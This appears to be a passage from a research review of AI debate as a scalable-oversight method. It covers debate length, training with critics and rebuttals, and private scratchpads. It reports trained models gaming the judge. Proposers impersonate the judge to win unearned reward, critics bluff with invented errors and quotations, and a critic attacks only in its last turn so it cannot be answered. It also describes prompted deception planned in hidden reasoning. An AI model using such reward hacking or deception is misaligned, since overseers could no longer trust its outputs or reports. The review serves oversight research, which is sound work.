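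Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their debates, possibly because the debaters could settle disputes by quoting a story. The researchers suggest watching for the problem on harder questions. They also let judges report low confidence, so a judge who couldn't follow a long argument could avoid being confidently wrong.

### One round, two rounds and as many as the judge wants

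The first human studies of debate on QuALITY used very short debates. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested one round in *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*, then added a round of refutation in *Two-turn debate doesn't help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*. Neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) let the judge decide when to end the debate, and accuracy was ten points higher with debate than with consultancy (p = 0.04). The studies differ in other ways too, so they don't establish that debate needs more than two rounds.

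| | Parrish and colleagues | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One or two rounds, fixed | Judge decided, 2.7 rounds on average |
| Judge's view of the story | The whole story for 90 seconds | Only what the debaters quoted |
| Judge's questions | None | Allowed after every round |
| Main result | No significant gain in accuracy | 84% with debate, 74% with consultancy |

The studies also sampled their questions differently and measured different benefits. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that needed more than a sentence or two of the story to answer, so that a single quotation would rarely settle a debate. Parrish and colleagues looked for an improvement in the judges' answers, while Michael and colleagues compared two ways of helping judges and did not measure how judges did without help. Without help, however, their judges would have done little better than chance,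 since in 91% of debates they began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

The average of 2.7 rounds is less than one round more than in the two-round study, which is a small difference. Michael and colleagues put more weight on the judge being able to ask questions, the judge seeing only quotations from the story, and the debate always being able to continue, which kept the debaters under pressure to be honest. Of these, the judge's restricted view has the best support from later work. The human judges in Khan and colleagues' study also saw only quotations, and they benefited from fixed-length debates whether or not they could ask questions. By contrast, a judge who has skimmed the whole story for 90 seconds may pay little attention to what the debaters add.

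Michael and colleagues have some evidence from their own experiment that short debates are risky. In 25% of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped after a single round, and in another 8% the judge had stopped immediately after switching sides, so neither debater could respond to the judge's new reasoning. They suggest requiring one more round in both situations. But there were only about 24 wrong verdicts, so the two groups contain about six and two debates. They also don't report how often judges who stopped after one round were right. If a quarter of the correct verdicts also came after one round, those judges were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

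Their comparison of people with GPT-4 as debaters suggests that length alone doesn't make a debate better. Debates between copies of GPT-4 averaged 3.8 rounds, over a round more than debates between people, but judges were right less often (78% against 84%), although this difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Of the text GPT-4 quoted, 35% had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3% for people. Judges also rated GPT-4 much worse at engaging with the opponent's arguments, at 1.6 on a five-point scale against 2.5 for people. Consultancies were also longer than debates between people, averaging four rounds, and revealed more of the story (5.8% against 3.5%), but judges were right less often.

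### Changing the number of rounds for models

Kenton and colleagues reduced the number of turns per debater from three to one, in both debate and consultancy, and found no significant effect. They report that Khan and colleagues similarly found that adding rounds did not make the judge more accurate on QuALITY. Since the debaters spoke simultaneously, a debate with one turn each contains two opening statements and no replies, so removing every opportunity to refute the opponent had no significant effect. This agrees with Arnesen and colleagues' control, in which refutation added at most two points over reading two separate cases.

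The experiment by Kenton and colleagues could still have missed a modest gain. If the two debate lengths led to different verdicts on a fifth of the 128 questions in each task, the formula for paired comparisons implies that the smallest detectable change was about six percentage points for the three hidden-text tasks together and about five for the five text tasks with nothing hidden.

The null result for hidden texts probably arises because the opening statements already contain the decisive evidence. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges can answer QuALITY questions straight after the first round, so pointing out flaws in the other side's answer gives no advantage. They support this with another result from Khan and colleagues, in which verified quotations alone helped the judge more than the same kind of quotations combined with arguments. If most of the benefit comes from the quotations,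 extra rounds can help only by adding better quotations.

That explanation doesn't cover tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge and the debaters can offer only arguments. On these tasks, the judge seems to be the bottleneck. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which Gemini Pro 1.5, their strongest judge, had picked the wrong answer. Twelve came from the logic test PrOntoQA, and in 11 of these the judge had made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use it. Another turn would have let that debater repeat a point the judge had already failed to follow.

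The other twelve errors came from TruthfulQA. In half of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had interpreted it to suit its answer. More rounds might clarify the question or confuse it further. Across both tasks, only three errors were due to poor arguments by the honest debater, the kind of failure that another turn could most directly fix. The sample is small and contains only errors, so it can't show how often a reply had prevented one.

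### Removing the rebuttals

Elasky and colleagues tested the effect of replies more directly in their experiment with programs and grid puzzles. In the opening-only format, the judge read the same answer and critic's assessment as in the full debate, but not the two rounds of speeches that followed. At least in the published programming transcript, both models were told in the prompt that they would discuss the solution over a series of rounds. The opening-only format is therefore close to a full debate cut short, and the comparison doesn't show how a critic would write if it expected no reply.

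The table shows what happened when the judge also read the rebuttals. The numbers of verdicts corrected and spoiled are calculated from the agreement and error rates that Elasky and colleagues published.

| Debater / judge | Verdicts unchanged | Corrected | Spoiled | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 96.3% of 976 | 14 | 22 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 99.2% of 120 | 1 | 0 | +0.8 |
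| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 94.1% of 119 | 4 | 3 | +0.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 93.6% of 982 | 37 | 26 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 86.6% of 988 | 67 | 65 | +0.2 |

The agreement between the two formats limits how much their accuracy can differ. Let g be the share of answers on which both formats lead to the same verdict. On those answers, both verdicts are right or both are wrong, so they contribute nothing to the difference. On the rest, one verdict is right and the other wrong, because the judge can only accept or reject. If the rebuttals correct a share c of all verdicts and spoil a share s, then

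c + s = 1 − g

change in accuracy = c − s

Accuracy can't change by more than 1 − g in either direction, and it rises by that much only if every changed verdict is a correction. For the three pairs that benefited from debate, the first three in the table, the maximum change is 3.7, 0.8 and 5.9 points. With Gemini, the only changed verdict was a correction, so accuracy rose by the maximum. With the other two pairs, corrections and new errors largely cancelled out, and accuracy changed by only 0.8 points.

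These limits apply only to the problems in the sample. With one changed verdict in 120 puzzles, the true rate of change for the Gemini pair could plausibly be as high as 4.6%. For the Opus pair, it could be nearly 12%. The result for the larger Qwen pair is the most secure because it is based on 976 problems. Elasky and colleagues also varied the prompt and the judge for that pair, and the rebuttals did not raise macro-F1 in any of the four combinations. Macro-F1 was 0.846 or 0.847 with the critic's opening alone and between 0.833 and 0.847 with the full debate.

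With gpt-oss, the rebuttals appeared to raise macro-F1 from 0.769 to 0.787, but the judge had scored 0.792 when it saw only the answer. At best, the rebuttals undid a small drop caused by the critic's opening. With the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, the rebuttals switched 104 verdicts from reject to accept and only 28 from accept to reject. Wrong acceptances rose from 11.1% to 14.9% of all verdicts, while wrong rejections fell from 11.4% to 7.5%. The proposer's defence seems to have made this judge more lenient without making it better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

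When there was no critic, letting the proposer defend its answer changed 28% of verdicts for the Gemini pair and 35% for the Opus pair, although some of the Gemini verdicts changed because the answer itself was different. With Opus, wrong rejections fell from 21.0% to 2.5% of verdicts, but wrong acceptances rose from 16.0% to 27.7%. The proposer's explanation helped the judge recognise correct grids but also made wrong ones more convincing. Once the judge had read an independent assessment, further speeches changed far fewer verdicts.

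### Why the replies did so little

The high agreement is less informative than it looks, because the critic was free to endorse the proposer's answer. In the three successful pairs it did so in 70% to 79% of cases, after which both models defended the same answer. The critic disputed about 221 programs with the larger Qwen pair, 36 grids with Gemini and 25 with Opus. The rebuttals changed at most 16%, 3% and 28% of the verdicts on these disputed answers, and the true shares are lower because some of the changed verdicts were on answers that nobody disputed. Because so few answers were disputed, the effect on them for the Opus pair could still be much larger than the overall limit of 5.9 points, although the net result was at most one more correct verdict out of 25.

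In one programming problem about picking two teams, the program was correct and both models described its workings correctly. After reading the full debate, the judge rejected it for a nonexistent bug, claiming that the program would overwrite the last item of a list when a position counter reached −1. The line just before checks for that case. Elasky and colleagues found several verdicts like this among programs that the judge had accepted after the critic's opening and rejected after the full debate. They attribute them to the original prompt, which told the judge to work through an example of its own. With the simpler prompt, the two formats both scored 0.847.

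When the models did disagree, they often failed to narrow the dispute as the theory requires. In a problem about a tournament, the critic traced the program by hand but left out a step that reduces a counter. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the same trace. On one grid puzzle, the critic misread a 6 as a 7 in the proposer's answer. The proposer quoted the row again, but the critic stood by its objection. A second round could have settled both disputes if the critic had rechecked its work. Elasky and colleagues chose these transcripts to illustrate particular failures, so they don't show how common those failures are.

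A judge can ignore a late reply even when it is useful. In the gpt-oss debate about the input n = 0, the critic did not raise that input until its final speech. The judge used its verdict to rebut a claim from an earlier turn and never addressed the new one. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the judge did about eight points worse when models argued about exam questions for five turns than when it read two separate cases.

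For one-off verdicts on tasks like these, leaving out the rebuttals is the sensible default. Doing so roughly halved the number of tokens per problem. Elasky and colleagues estimate that it cut the cost of judging the whole set, not counting the initial answers, from $58 to $21 for the larger Qwen pair, from $59 to $15 for Gemini and from $184 to $91 for Opus. They limit this advice to verdicts given without training. Kenton and colleagues qualify their own result in a similar way, since models might learn to make better use of a second round.

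A stronger test of length would look only at answers that the critic disputes in its opening. This selection is fair because the critic raises the dispute before the judge or either debater sees any rebuttal. If replies change a fifth of the disputed verdicts, detecting a five-point gain would take about 620 disputes. The critic in the larger Qwen pair objects to 23% of programs, so the experimenter would need about 2,700 problems.

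## Changing the length of debates used for training

Rebuttals hardly changed the verdicts when the debaters were untrained, but that result only covers the arguments models write before training. Training makes arguments more or less common depending on which ones the judge's verdicts reward, and an extra turn changes those rewards. A rebuttal that makes no difference at the start of training can therefore matter later.

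### How an extra turn changes the reward

In an invented example, a critic assesses correct solutions, and its reward is the share of the judge's votes that go against the proposer. The critic earns 0.1 on average if it concedes that the solution is correct and 0.4 if it makes up an error. A rebuttal would expose the made-up error and bring the critic's reward back to 0.1.

Suppose the critic bluffs on only 2% of correct solutions before training. The judge then votes against correct solutions 10.6% of the time without a rebuttal and 10% with one, so the rebuttal barely changes the result at this stage. But without rebuttals, the critic's reward for bluffing is four times its reward for conceding, so training will make bluffing more common. Once the critic bluffs 80% of the time, the judge votes against correct solutions 34% of the time. With rebuttals, the figure stays at 10% because the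 critic gets no more reward for bluffing than for conceding.

Untrained critics also give the proposer little to rebut. In the May 2026 experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the critics in the pairs that benefited from debate endorsed most of the answers. A critic rewarded only for defeating the proposer has no reason to endorse an answer.

The measure of success also changes, because the aim is now a more accurate proposer. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that published a study of debate training in 2026, points out that the proposer can improve without the judge becoming more accurate, as long as correct answers earn more reward than wrong ones on average. Suppose 70% of answers are correct, and the judge accepts 30% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are right only 48% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9), but a correct answer still earns three times as much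 reward on average as a wrong one.

### Training with a critique

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues compared training on debates of three different lengths. They trained a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems, the half of the dataset kept out of training. The larger model began slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so the capability gap emerged during training.

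The formats were:

- solution only, where the judge reads the proposer's solution and decides whether the final answer is correct
- solution and critique, where a critic responds to the solution before the judge decides
- solution, critique and rebuttal, where the proposer also answers the critic

The first format is ordinary RLAIF, reinforcement learning in which a model's verdict supplies the reward. The judge voted eight times on each transcript. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the rest. An extra turn could therefore change the reward without changing the majority verdict, for example by raising the proposer's votes from five to seven.

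One model played both solver and critic. For each problem, the software chose one turn at random, kept the earlier turns fixed, sampled several versions of the chosen turn, and updated the model using only those versions. When the debate included a critique, about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems and the rest trained it to criticise. The researchers also cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, so debate took longer to reach its peak.

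For a ceiling, they used RLVR, in which a program compares the final answer with the known one and supplies the reward. The peak accuracies on the validation problems were 72.6% for RLAIF, 74.7% for debate with a critique and 77.3% for RLVR. With one more decimal place, the share of the gap recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

The ceiling comes from a single run. If the true ceiling were 75.9%, the lower end of its 95% interval, debate would have recovered about two thirds of the gap. The RLAIF figure is an average over three runs, and the debate figure is an average over four runs that differed in their word limits or prompts. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than RLAIF's, but acknowledge that this is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

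They consider debate's stability after the peak more important than this gain, because on tasks without an answer key nobody can tell where the peak is and stop there.

### What the models learned to do

Without a critic, the proposer learned to write remarks in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. About 90% of solutions contained such remarks when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did at 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

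One problem describes a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. The boss adds nine letters to the pile in order during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The solver must count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer answered 128, reasoning that any subset of letters 1 to 7 could remain (2⁷ = 128) and that letter 9 would always be typed next. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the other letters are done. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, so the correct total is 704. No critic took part, but the proposer added comments in which "Bob", the critic's name in the debate format, found no flaws and the judge praised the logic. The actual judge repeated the proposer's argument and accepted 128.

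With a real critic present, the proposer stopped using these tricks, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out skipped steps, which convinced the judge, and to quibble about the wording of problems, which seldom won a majority of votes. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even in runs where its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, because the reward for defeating the proposer outweighed the instruction.

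In one late debate, the proposer correctly found both values of x for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence. The critic claimed the proposer had contradicted itself when checking a special case. The judge worked through the algebra, found no contradiction and accepted the answer. In another, the proposer minimised an expression by using a boundary value that the variables could never reach. The critic pointed this out in a few sentences, and the judge checked the point and rejected the answer.

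Win rates can stay stable while both sides improve, so Kenton and colleagues matched proposers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training to check whether learning had stopped. The critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the training and the proposer after about 40%, when accuracy also levelled off.

### Adding a rebuttal for a weaker judge

In preliminary runs with the standard judge, adding a rebuttal showed no advantage. Kenton and colleagues suspected that this judge could already solve enough of the problems on its own. They weakened it by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its visible reply to fewer than fifty words, so it would have to rely more on the debate.

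The weakened judge's verdicts tracked the truth best when there was a rebuttal, less well with only a critique, and worst with the solution alone. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. When trained under the weakened judge with a rebuttal, the proposer came close to the accuracy it had reached under the standard judge with a critique. The quality of the verdicts started lower but declined at a similar rate, and Kenton and colleagues suggest that this rate may matter more than the starting level.

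The transcripts help explain the difference. Without a rebuttal, the critic mostly bluffed, and the judge was easily swayed. The critic made up quotations from the solution, claimed the proposer had misread the question, and wrote in bold and capitals. With a rebuttal, the critic behaved much the same, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. In one example, the proposer correctly solved a problem about two numbers x and y with xʸ = yˣ. The critic urged the judge to examine a derivative closely, without naming an error. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and explained its purpose, and the judge accepted the answer.

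The proposer's replies got worse in another way, since they too became full of capitals and accusations. Kenton and colleagues call the result a tentative point in favour of longer debates and say they had hoped for better behaviour from both sides.

The rebuttal answers the critique, but it also adds text from the stronger model and gives the proposer the last word. Any of these could have helped the judge. An experimenter could isolate the effect of answering the critique by having the proposer write a second statement of the same length without seeing it. If accuracy rises just as much, the benefit doesn't come from answering the critic.

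Kenton and colleagues also tested prompts that told the models to mislead the judge. The proposer was told to give a wrong final answer, and accuracy started much lower. Training overrode the prompt, and accuracy recovered to a similar peak in each debate format. With the weakened judge and a critic also prompted to mislead, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge kept believing them. The proposer still improved about as much as it did in ordinary debates, so worse verdicts from the judge do not always stop the proposer from improving.

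### Limits on the length of a critique

In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. The judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. If the critic always wins, the proposer gets no reward for either correct or wrong solutions and can't learn which are better. Kenton and colleagues think that training with current models and formats will lead to judge hacking unless the experimenter restricts the players.

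Each run limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized any excess in proportion to its length. The original solution had no word limit. Limiting the critiques and rebuttals stopped the critic from dominating. The three limits led to similar peak accuracies, although each was tested in only one run. At 150 words, the critic was more aggressive and occasionally gained an advantage over the proposer, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

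The drawback of the limit is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain. A critic who finds a subtle gap in a long proof may have room to say where it is but not why it matters, which is the part a weak judge most needs. The limit also complicates experiments on the number of turns, because a rebuttal may help only by giving debaters room for what they couldn't fit in the first exchange. The usual control, a debate with fewer turns and longer speeches, might bring back the judge hacking that the limit was meant to prevent.

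A separate experiment suggests that more room to write may not be enough. Kenton and colleagues kept the proposer fixed and used the known answers to train the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for classifying them correctly, but it improved slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its votes too erratic. In ordinary debate training, the critic gets more reward for attacking than for persuading the judge of the truth, and attacking seems easier to learn.

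### Debates with two and four turns

Another 2026 experiment, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, also trained debaters on mathematics, but judge hacking got worse. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The questions came from the harder levels of MATH, a widely used set of competition problems. In the two-turn format, the proposer gave a solution and the critic attacked it. The four-turn format added a rebuttal and a final statement by the critic.

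The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in both formats. It ended higher than that of a proposer trained with no critic, but lower than that of one trained on the known answers. However, the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it had found an error. In the four-turn format, it also learned to agree with the proposer in its first critique, then call the solution wrong in its final statement. By then the proposer had used its only rebuttal and could not respond.

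After about 50 training steps in the four-turn format, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The proposer kept improving anyway, which is possible as long as the judge rejects wrong solutions more often than correct ones, as in the example where it accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The proposer can't keep improving if the judge ends up rejecting everything.

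When the researchers used a copy of the debaters' own model as the judge, the critic behaved similarly, but the judge declined more slowly and less severely. The formats produced almost the same accuracy with this judge, probably because it could tell correct solutions from wrong ones nearly perfectly at the start and so had little need for a critic.

The curves come from a single random seed, so another run could rank the formats differently. The researchers also spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the format without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the debaters could already solve most of these problems, and that the researchers restricted the debaters' private reasoning to make room for improvement. Some of the gain in accuracy could therefore come from the debaters learning to work within that restriction.

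Speaking last cannot fully explain the judge hacking, because the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' format without a rebuttal, and the standard judge's verdicts remained reliable there. The looser word limit is a more likely cause. Critics in the MATH experiment could write several times as much as critics in that format, and they behaved like the critics in Kenton and colleagues' unlimited runs. But the judge, the problems and the debaters also differed, and nobody has varied the word limit alone in the MATH setup.

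### Whether the critic needs training

Debate training usually improves both sides at once. To test whether improving the critic contributes anything, Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection, a substitute for training that needs less compute. The experimenter samples many responses and favours the ones that score best with the judge, without updating the model.

For each question, the team sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest format, 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge's score was the probability it gave to the solution being correct. For each solution, the team calculated the score it would receive from the judge after the critic had picked its most damaging critique from m samples. They then calculated which solution the proposer would pick from n samples if it wanted the highest of these scores. If the solutions are ranked from worst to best,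 the chance of selecting the one in position k out of N is

P(k) = (k / N)ⁿ − ((k − 1) / N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the top-ranked one has an 18% chance of being selected when n = 10, compared with 2% when n = 1. So the team can increase the selection pressure on each side separately without generating anything new.

They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and Qwen3.6-35B as the main judge. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (mathematical proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can check). They chose questions that Sonnet answered correctly in some, but no more than 60%, of its attempts.

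When the proposer optimised its solutions against the judge alone, its win rate on the programming questions rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critique reversed the fall in accuracy and also reduced judge hacking on the Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and grid puzzles but lowered it on Lean. To check whether the extra text explained these gains, the team gave a proposer without a critic as many extra thinking tokens as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on programming and grid puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on Lean.

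Optimising the critic by having it pick the best of ten critiques made no detectable difference on any of the three tasks, compared with a critic that just followed its prompt. The team doesn't conclude that training the critic is pointless, because accuracy was already near its maximum on some tasks, the sample was small, and the estimates became noisier as the critic grew more selective.

The paper's example of a better critic also shows that the selection can reward a persuasive critique whose reasoning is wrong. A program used a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. One critique tried a network with a centre and two outer points, calculated an average of 6 moves, and wrongly reported that the formula passed. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A more persuasive critique used the same network, calculated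 4 moves and declared the formula refuted, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The true average is 5, because it takes one move to reach the first outer point and an average of four more to reach the other. The second critique therefore reached the right conclusion through faulty arithmetic.

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that the critic must learn alongside the proposer, because debate with a frozen critic did no better than RLAIF in their preliminary runs. A follow-up analysis posted with the Arcadia Alignment study could reconcile the results. Averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while choosing the harshest critique added little except on programming questions with a rebuttal. The unoptimised critic in the main study already benefited from this averaging. In Kenton and colleagues' training, each solution faced only one critique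 at a time, so a frozen critic gave a much noisier signal.

The amount of optimisation could also explain the disagreement. Best-of-N selects among responses the model can already write, separately for each question, so it cannot carry a trick from one question to the next. The proposer in the RLAIF runs did this when it learned to impersonate the judge. Such tricks seem to generalise easily. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, the ability to persuade the judge transferred to new problems better than mathematical skill did. A fixed critic might be good enough against a proposer that chooses the best of 20 solutions but fail against one trained for thousands of updates.

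### Training a prover and an estimator

None of these experiments tested the longer, branching debates that theorists have designed for arguments with a hidden flaw. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models on one such debate, using questions from QuALITY. In this game, which comes from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, an estimator assigns probabilities to a prover's smaller claims.

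They began with two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and later tried versions with 3 and 8 billion. Stronger models checked the last claim in each chain. The estimator's penalty for each claim was the Brier score, (y − p)², where p is the probability the estimator gave that the claim was true, and y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The prover earned rewards for finding claims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct answers.

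Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear trend. In a sample transcript from the 3-billion-parameter version, the estimator's probabilities were all close to 0.5. That is the safest guess for an estimator that can't distinguish true claims from false ones, because the penalty is 0.25 whether the claim is true or false. The prover's average reward stayed negative or near zero, and the smallest prover hardly changed from its starting model. Its claims often had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support.

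Guan and Hou say in their abstract that models exploit the estimator's weaknesses. The results give little support for this, because a prover that has barely changed can't have learned a new way to exploit the estimator. They also argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, but they list small models, shallow debates and unreliable checks of the final claims among their limitations. The experiment is better evidence that these models could not play the game than that the game's incentives are wrong. Guan and Hou sensibly recommend making the checks reliable and training the estimator separately before the two sides compete.

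### Signs of judge hacking and possible remedies

The table compares the experiments in which training or selection had a clear effect.

| Experiment | Turns | Last speaker | Sign of judge hacking | Proposer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, standard judge | Solution | Proposer | Judge accepts more wrong solutions | Rose, then fell |
| Same, standard judge | Solution, critique | Critic | Quibbles that rarely win | Rose and held up |
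| Same, weakened judge | Solution, critique | Critic | Invented quotations sway the judge | Lower than with a rebuttal |
| Same, weakened judge | Solution, critique, rebuttal | Proposer | Both sides bluster | Close to standard judge with critique |
| MATH experiment, weak judge | Solution, critique, rebuttal, final statement | Critic | Judge rejects more correct solutions | Rose |
| Arcadia Alignment, programming | Solution | Proposer | Win rate rises as accuracy falls | Fell |

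Judge hacking by the proposer makes the judge accept wrong solutions, while judge hacking by the critic makes it reject correct ones. An experimenter who watches only for a suspiciously high proposer reward will miss the second kind, because it lowers the proposer's reward. Recording the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong solutions separately throughout training is safer. For tasks without known answers, this requires mixing in some questions that have them.

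Word limits are the only proposed remedy that researchers have shown to work in training. They remove the advantage of writing more, but they don't stop a critic from inventing errors or quotations, as the critics facing the weakened judge often did. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, debates in which the judge could declare a draw did no better than RLAIF.

The paper on the MATH experiment suggests having both sides write their final statements simultaneously, so that the critic no longer sees the rebuttal before its last attack. The critic could still agree at first and raise a new objection at the end, when the proposer can't answer it. Preventing this would also require a rule that final statements address only points already raised, and a judge able to enforce it.

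They also suggest a large penalty for the critic whenever the proposer shows that a critique is spurious. In the invented example at the start, a bluff earned 0.4 and a concession 0.1. If the proposer exposes 30% of bluffs, conceding scores higher only when the penalty is greater than 1, because a penalty of 1 lowers the average score for bluffing to 0.4 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.1, the same as for conceding. But if the same weak judge decides which critiques are spurious, the proposer will learn to call every critique spurious. With a penalty of 1 and a judge that wrongly agrees 10% of the time, an honest critic would lose 0.1 per objection on average, and more if the proposer gets better at persuading the judge. The researchers have not yet reported a training run with either change.

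## Giving debaters a private scratchpad

In the training runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic reasoned before each critique in a scratchpad that neither the judge nor the proposer could read. The critic could use it to find a real error or to plan a bluff, so whether a scratchpad makes the judge more accurate depends on which use has the larger effect.

### What a debater can do before it speaks

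A language model generates each word based on those before it, so a debater without a scratchpad has to commit to an argument in its first sentence, before it has worked through the problem. A private scratchpad lets it first solve the problem, look for its opponent's mistake and decide which points to use.

The problem about the secretary's letters shows how this could help a critic. The proposer answered 128 because it assumed that the secretary could type each set of remaining letters in only one order, starting with letter 9. In a scratchpad, a critic could test that assumption on the case where letter 5 is the only one of the first seven still in the pile. If the secretary typed letter 9 before lunch, only letter 5 remains. If not, letter 9 could come before or after letter 5. The proposer counted only one of these three possibilities. The critic could then present only this case in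 its speech, where even a weak judge could check it.

A scratchpad should matter most when speeches are short, because a debater without one has to use part of its speech to work things out. Kenton and colleagues did not count private reasoning towards the word limit, so a critic limited to 50 words could still check the whole solution before speaking.

Debaters with a scratchpad can still argue badly. Every debater in the experiment by Khan and colleagues had one, yet in the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater chose poor quotations 67% of the time and failed to answer its opponent properly 26% of the time. Some debates had both faults.

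### Planning a deception

Kenton and colleagues described how a dishonest debater might use a scratchpad when they tested whether training would override an instruction to mislead. They told the proposer to solve the problem correctly in its hidden reasoning, choose a subtle mistake, check that the mistake changed the final answer, and then write the rest of the solution as carefully as an honest one. Without a scratchpad, a proposer would have to invent the mistake while writing the solution, with no chance to check that it worked.

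At the start of training, the proposer did this badly. It made unexplained leaps and gave final answers that its own working didn't support. Sometimes it revealed the deception in the visible solution, for example by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". So the scratchpad did not make this model good at deceiving. Kenton and colleagues call the test mild, since they only instructed the model to mislead. A model that had learned to deceive during training might plan much better.

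A critic can mislead the judge without being told to lie. In one of their two standard prompts, Kenton and colleagues instructed a critic that found no error to direct the judge's attention to the most important part of the solution, without suggesting that the solution was correct. A critic following this instruction could conclude in its scratchpad that the solution was right and then cast doubt on it in its speech, so the judge would learn more from the private conclusion than from the speech.

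Showing the judge the scratchpad during training could backfire, because reasoning that persuades the judge would then earn reward, and the model can learn to write whatever reassures the judge. The proposer that impersonated the judge did something similar in its visible solutions. In the solution that gave 128, it included a reminder of what the judge would reward and predicted an "easy win". Hiding the reasoning avoids this direct pressure, but training still affects it, because rewarding a speech also reinforces the reasoning that led to it.

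### Who sees the reasoning in existing experiments

The experiments differ in whether debaters reason before they speak, how much they can write, and who reads it.

| Experiment | Reasoning before a speech | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Scratchpad for every debater and consultant | Only its writer |
| Arnesen and colleagues | None | – |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Scratchpad before every solution, critique and rebuttal, outside the word limit | Only its writer |
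| MATH experiment, four turns | Up to 768 tokens before the solution and the first critique | Only its writer |
| Elasky and colleagues | Critic reasons before it agrees or disagrees | Both debaters |

The first two rows can't show whether the scratchpad made a difference, because the two studies also differed in other ways. Arnesen and colleagues adapted their prompts from those of Khan and colleagues but asked for the speech straight away. Both groups used hidden stories from QuALITY, and their judges reached almost the same accuracy after a debate, 77% without a scratchpad and 76% with one. However, Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo and picked the best of 16 versions of each speech, while Arnesen and colleagues trained a much smaller model to win. The number of rounds also differed, and only Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their judge. The scratchpad could have helped Khan and colleagues'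 debaters about as much as training helped those of Arnesen and colleagues.

Both training experiments on mathematics kept the reasoning private, but they allowed different amounts of it. The MATH experiment limited each piece of text, private or public, to 768 tokens, or a little under 600 words. Kenton and colleagues did not need to restrict their model's reasoning this way, because it still had a lot to learn about their harder problems.

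In the four-turn format of the MATH experiment, the debaters also had no scratchpad before the rebuttal or the critic's final statement, but the critic still learned to switch from agreement to attack there. It may have planned the switch in its earlier scratchpad, or training may have made the switch a habit that needed no planning, so removing the scratchpad before a speech would not necessarily prevent such a trick. The critics trained by Kenton and colleagues, who had a scratchpad before every speech, caused much less trouble with the standard judge. However, their speeches were also much shorter, and the models and problems were different.

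Elasky and colleagues let the critic reason about the answer before choosing its side, then showed that reasoning to both debaters for the rest of the debate. This should make it easier for the proposer to answer the critic's real objection. The rebuttals still hardly changed the judge's verdicts, so for untrained models, showing the opponent the reasoning wasn't enough to make rebuttals useful. It may still have improved them, but the researchers didn't test a version with the reasoning hidden for comparison. The critic was also free to agree with a correct answer, so it had less to hide than a critic rewarded only for attacking.

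### Evidence from other kinds of preparation

Comparing these studies can't isolate the effect of a scratchpad. Experiments on other ways of preparing a speech out of the judge's sight are indirect evidence, but they help predict what an ablation might find.

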